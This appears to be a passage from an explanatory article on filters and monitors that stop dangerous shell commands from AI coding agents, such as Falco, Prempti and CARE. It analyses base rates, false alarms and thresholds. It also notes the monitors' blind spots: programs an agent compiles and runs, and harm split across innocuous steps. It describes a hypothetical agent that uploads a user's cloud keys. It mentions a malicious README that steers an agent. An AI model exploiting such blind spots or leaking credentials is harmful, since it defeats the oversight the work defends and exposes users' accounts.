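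A cloud audit log is the only one of the four that shows what someone did with the key. It would record the deletion of a storage bucket whether the request came from `aws` or from a Python script. But copying a key sends nothing to the provider, so a theft leaves no entry until the thief uses the key. The log then attributes the request to Maria's account, whoever sent it. An investigator has to match the log with records from her computer, and the match isn't always exact. The Falco project suggests comparing its alerts with the Kubernetes audit log to find the user or token behind a shell session, and describes the match as "fuzzy".

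Falco's developers have also built Prempti, an experimental program that intercepts Claude Code's tool calls before they run and, by default, refuses to let them read or write `~/.aws` (Grasso, *Introducing Prempti*, CNCF, 2026). Unlike Falco, Prempti can block actions, but it monitors only tool calls, not the whole machine. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti detects those two commands but nothing the program does afterwards. *Introducing Prempti* describes the right default policies as "still being worked out".

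### Why rare dangers make for poor warnings

Because most commands are harmless, CARE can stop more harmless commands than dangerous ones even with a false-positive rate of 0.91%. Liu and colleagues work through an example of 10,000 commands, 1% of them dangerous. CARE detects 75.91% of dangerous commands, so it stops 76 of the 100 and misses 24. It also stops 0.91% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or about 90. Of its 166 stops, 76 are right, a precision of about 46%.

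The general formula, where *p* is the share of commands that are dangerous, is:

precision = detection rate × *p* / (detection rate × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*))

The next table applies it to 10,000 commands, with CARE's two rates held constant.

| Share that is dangerous | Dangerous, stopped | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, as in CARE's main test | 3,036 | 964 | 55 | 98% |
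| 10% | 759 | 241 | 82 | 90% |
| 1% | 76 | 24 | 90 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 91 | 8% |

The filter is the same in every row. It looks nearly perfect in the test because 220 of the 549 test commands were dangerous, a far higher share than a developer would expect from an agent doing ordinary work. CARE's F1 score of 85.64% would also fall if dangerous commands were rarer, because F1 depends on precision.

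Filters with higher false-positive rates are right much less often. If 1% of commands are dangerous, the model judge that reads every command would be right about 6% of the times it stops one. For Granite Guardian, IBM's safety model, the figure would be under 2%.

CARE's false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only three false alarms among 329 commands. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.6%. If 1% of commands were dangerous, that range would put CARE's precision between 22% and 71%. Without its model judge, CARE would wrongly stop about 180 commands instead of 90, and its precision would be about 30%.

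Warnings can be infrequent even when precision is low. If Maria's agent runs 200 commands a day, it takes 50 days to run 10,000, so 90 false alarms come to fewer than two a day. That rate is nearly the same in the last two rows of the table, but the chance that any given alarm is right changes.

A filter with 8% precision can still be worth using. It wrongly stops about 12 commands for each one it rightly stops, but a stolen administrator's key does a company far more harm than 12 short delays. This argument works best when the filter refuses commands automatically. If Maria has to decide each time, she will learn that almost every warning is false, and she may get used to approving commands without reading them and approve a dangerous one.

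The share of dangerous commands also varies with the situation. Most of Maria's sessions may contain none, while a session in a project with a malicious README may contain several. A warning in the second session is much more likely to be right, even from the same filter with the same score. A filter could therefore be stricter in projects from strangers, but it would need information that CARE doesn't receive.

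### Moving the threshold

A company that finds 24 missed commands in 100 unacceptable could make the filter more sensitive, which in CARE means lowering the score at which a command gets a warning. Liu and colleagues tried several threshold scores on the main test, using the version of CARE that has no model judge and blocks every command that gets a warning. The last column adds what the precision would be if 1% of commands were dangerous.

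| Warning threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96.82% | 26.14% | 4% |
| 0.10 | 96.82% | 23.10% | 4% |
| 0.15 (default) | 75.91% | 1.82% | 30% |
| 0.20 | 65.00% | 1.82% | 27% |
| 0.30 | 35.91% | 1.52% | 19% |

With the threshold lowered from 0.15 to 0.10, CARE catches nearly all the dangerous commands but also stops almost a quarter of the harmless ones. Per 10,000 commands, it would stop 21 more dangerous ones and about 2,100 more harmless ones, or roughly 100 extra false alarms for each extra catch.

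The jump is sudden because unknown programs (0.105) and plain downloads (0.12) score between the two thresholds. At 0.10, CARE in effect stops any program it doesn't recognize. CARE's "strict" mode uses this lower threshold, so without the judge it would presumably stop the same quarter of harmless commands.

Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because it lowers precision, the share of stopped commands that are dangerous. CARE stops six harmless commands at the default setting. At 0.30 it still stops five of them, but it misses more than half of the dangerous commands it had caught. It scores these harmless commands as high as real attacks, and one of them may be like the `rsync` upload that scored 0.345. No threshold can separate such commands from real attacks, so the filter needs other information, such as the user's request.

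The default is therefore close to the best available setting for this test. This is unsurprising, since Liu and colleagues chose it using similar commands from the same collections. The test doesn't show whether the default suits other commands.

### Commands from other collections

Liu and colleagues also tested CARE on dangerous commands from three sources outside the main test, with an equal number of harmless commands for each source. CARE stopped between 8.13% and 13.04% of the harmless commands, about 9 to 14 times the rate in the main test. If those rates held in real work and the detection rate stayed the same as before, between 6% and 9% of CARE's stops would be right with 1% of commands dangerous, and fewer than 1% would be right with 0.1% dangerous.

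Part of the increase comes from how the researchers chose the harmless commands. They drew them from a pool of 547, of which 170 (31%) were deliberately misleading. These contain words that often signal danger but do something ordinary, such as deleting temporary files or setting normal permissions on a folder. If CARE wrongly stopped the other 377 as rarely as it stopped harmless commands in the main test, it would have to stop about a third of the misleading ones to produce these rates. Liu and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two groups, so this can't be checked.

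It is hard to say whether the pool is too difficult, because agents that build software often delete folders and change permissions, and a realistic test should include some misleading commands. In other ways the pool is too easy, because the researchers removed every command with an obviously alarming word from the group of 377 and took commands with `sudo` out of the misleading group. The pool had nothing like Maria's harmless `sudo apt install jq`, which CARE would deny.

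The short list of 22 regular expressions flagged few of the same harmless commands. The counts for two of the sources can be calculated from the published scores. One is the GTFOBins catalog, represented here by programs that were set aside when CARE's rules were written. The other is Exploit-DB, an archive of published attack code.

| Filter | GTFOBins: dangerous stopped, of 69 | GTFOBins: harmless stopped, of 69 | Exploit-DB: dangerous stopped, of 123 | Exploit-DB: harmless stopped, of 123 |
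|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 22 regular expressions | 24 | 0 | 86 | 2 |
| CARE | 41 | 9 | 66 | 10 |

On the Exploit-DB commands, the simple list stopped more attacks than CARE and raised fewer false alarms. Liu and colleagues explain that published attack code often contains stock destructive commands, which keywords catch easily. On the GTFOBins commands, CARE stopped many more attacks than the list but also raised false alarms. The list detected only 17% of attacks in the main test, so its results depend even more than CARE's on where the commands come from. But for a company that mainly wants its warnings to be believed, a list that rarely stops harmless commands has an advantage that F1 scores on balanced tests tend to hide.

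### What false alarms cost an agent

A false alarm matters less if the agent can find another way to do its job. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave an agent 300 harmless tasks, such as counting the different browsers in a web server's log, and let it take up to five turns on each.

| Filter | Tasks solved | Commands refused | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.33% | 0 | 1.69 |
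| CARE | 65.33% | 4 | 1.70 |
| CARE without its model judge | 64.33% | 16 | 1.74 |
| Model judge that reads every command | 57.67% | 176 | 2.11 |
| Granite Guardian | 49.33% | 529 | 2.86 |

CARE's four refusals did the agent no measurable harm. The 300 tasks averaged 1.70 turns each, or about 510 turns in total, so CARE refused 0.8% of turns, which is consistent with the main test's false-positive rate. That low rate seems realistic for tasks like these.

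The less precise filters did more harm than their error rates would suggest. Granite Guardian refused 131 commands when the agent had one attempt per task and 529 when it had up to five, because an agent that tried again usually proposed something similar and was refused again. False alarms therefore come in clusters, and a single misjudged task can use up all of an agent's attempts.

These were short text-processing and file tasks, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that deploys software or repairs a cloud login. Such an agent's commands would name credential paths far more often, and CARE refuses any command it recognizes as touching a path that contains secrets.

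### Harm spread over several commands

Each command so far has been either dangerous or harmless by itself, but some harm comes only from a sequence of reasonable steps. Suppose Maria asks her agent to back up her settings, and it packs several hidden folders, including `~/.aws`, into an archive inside her project. The next day she asks it to publish the project, and it uploads everything there, which puts her keys on the internet.

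CARE can't connect the two commands because it checks each one separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. Liu and colleagues place such cases outside CARE's scope, including programs that an agent downloads in one step and runs in a later one, data that leaks a little at a time, and changes to the environment that affect later commands. They note that every step must still pass the filter. That gives CARE several chances to stop the sequence, provided at least one step looks risky by itself. In Maria's case, CARE might stop the backup if the command names the credentials file. If it names only the home directory, neither command has to mention a secret.

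A filter that keeps track of an agent's earlier actions could be right more often. Strands Box, for example, can block web requests after an agent has read customer data. This is hard to do for cloud keys, because AWS's tool may read the credentials file each time the agent runs the tool. A rule that blocked all uploads after such a read would stop most cloud work after the first command.

Judging whole sessions also makes the base-rate problem worse. Suppose a harmless session has 200 commands, each with a 0.91% chance of a false alarm. If the errors were independent, 84% of such sessions would contain at least one. False alarms cluster, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a system that flagged a session after one warning would still flag many harmless ones. The system would need to look for particular combinations, such as reading a file that contains secrets and then uploading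 its contents, and to track the data between the two steps.

### Finding the true frequency

Nobody can say which row of the base-rate table describes real agents. Liu and colleagues write that the true ratio of safe to dangerous commands is "not estimable from public corpora alone". Collections like Atomic Red Team (attacks) and NL2Bash (everyday commands) each cover only one kind of command, and their sizes reflect what their creators chose to gather.

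Researchers could measure how often a warning would be right using labelled logs of real sessions, like those needed to test denylists against accidents. They would take a random sample of all the commands agents proposed, including those no filter stopped, and decide whether each was dangerous. They would also need the conversation and a record of which files each command opened, since an `aws` command doesn't show which key it used.

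The sample would have to be large. If researchers labelled 10,000 commands and found 10 dangerous ones, the true share could plausibly be between 0.05% and 0.18%. That would be enough to estimate CARE's precision at between about 4% and 13%, if its false-positive rate held. But 10 dangerous commands are far too few to measure a detection rate. To measure one without labelling millions of commands, researchers could label every command that any of several filters stopped, and a random sample of the rest.

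A company can measure precision on its own machines with much less work, because it has to label only the alarms. Prempti has a mode that checks every tool call and logs the result without blocking anything, and Grasso recommends using it for a few sessions to tune the rules before turning on enforcement. At CARE's rates, 10,000 commands would produce 100 to 170 alarms, which one person could review in a day or two. This review would not show how many dangerous commands raised no alarm.

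Even a good estimate would need updating, because the share of dangerous commands would rise during an attack like the one on Nx and may fall as models make fewer mistakes. A filter's precision would rise and fall with that share, even if its rules stayed the same.
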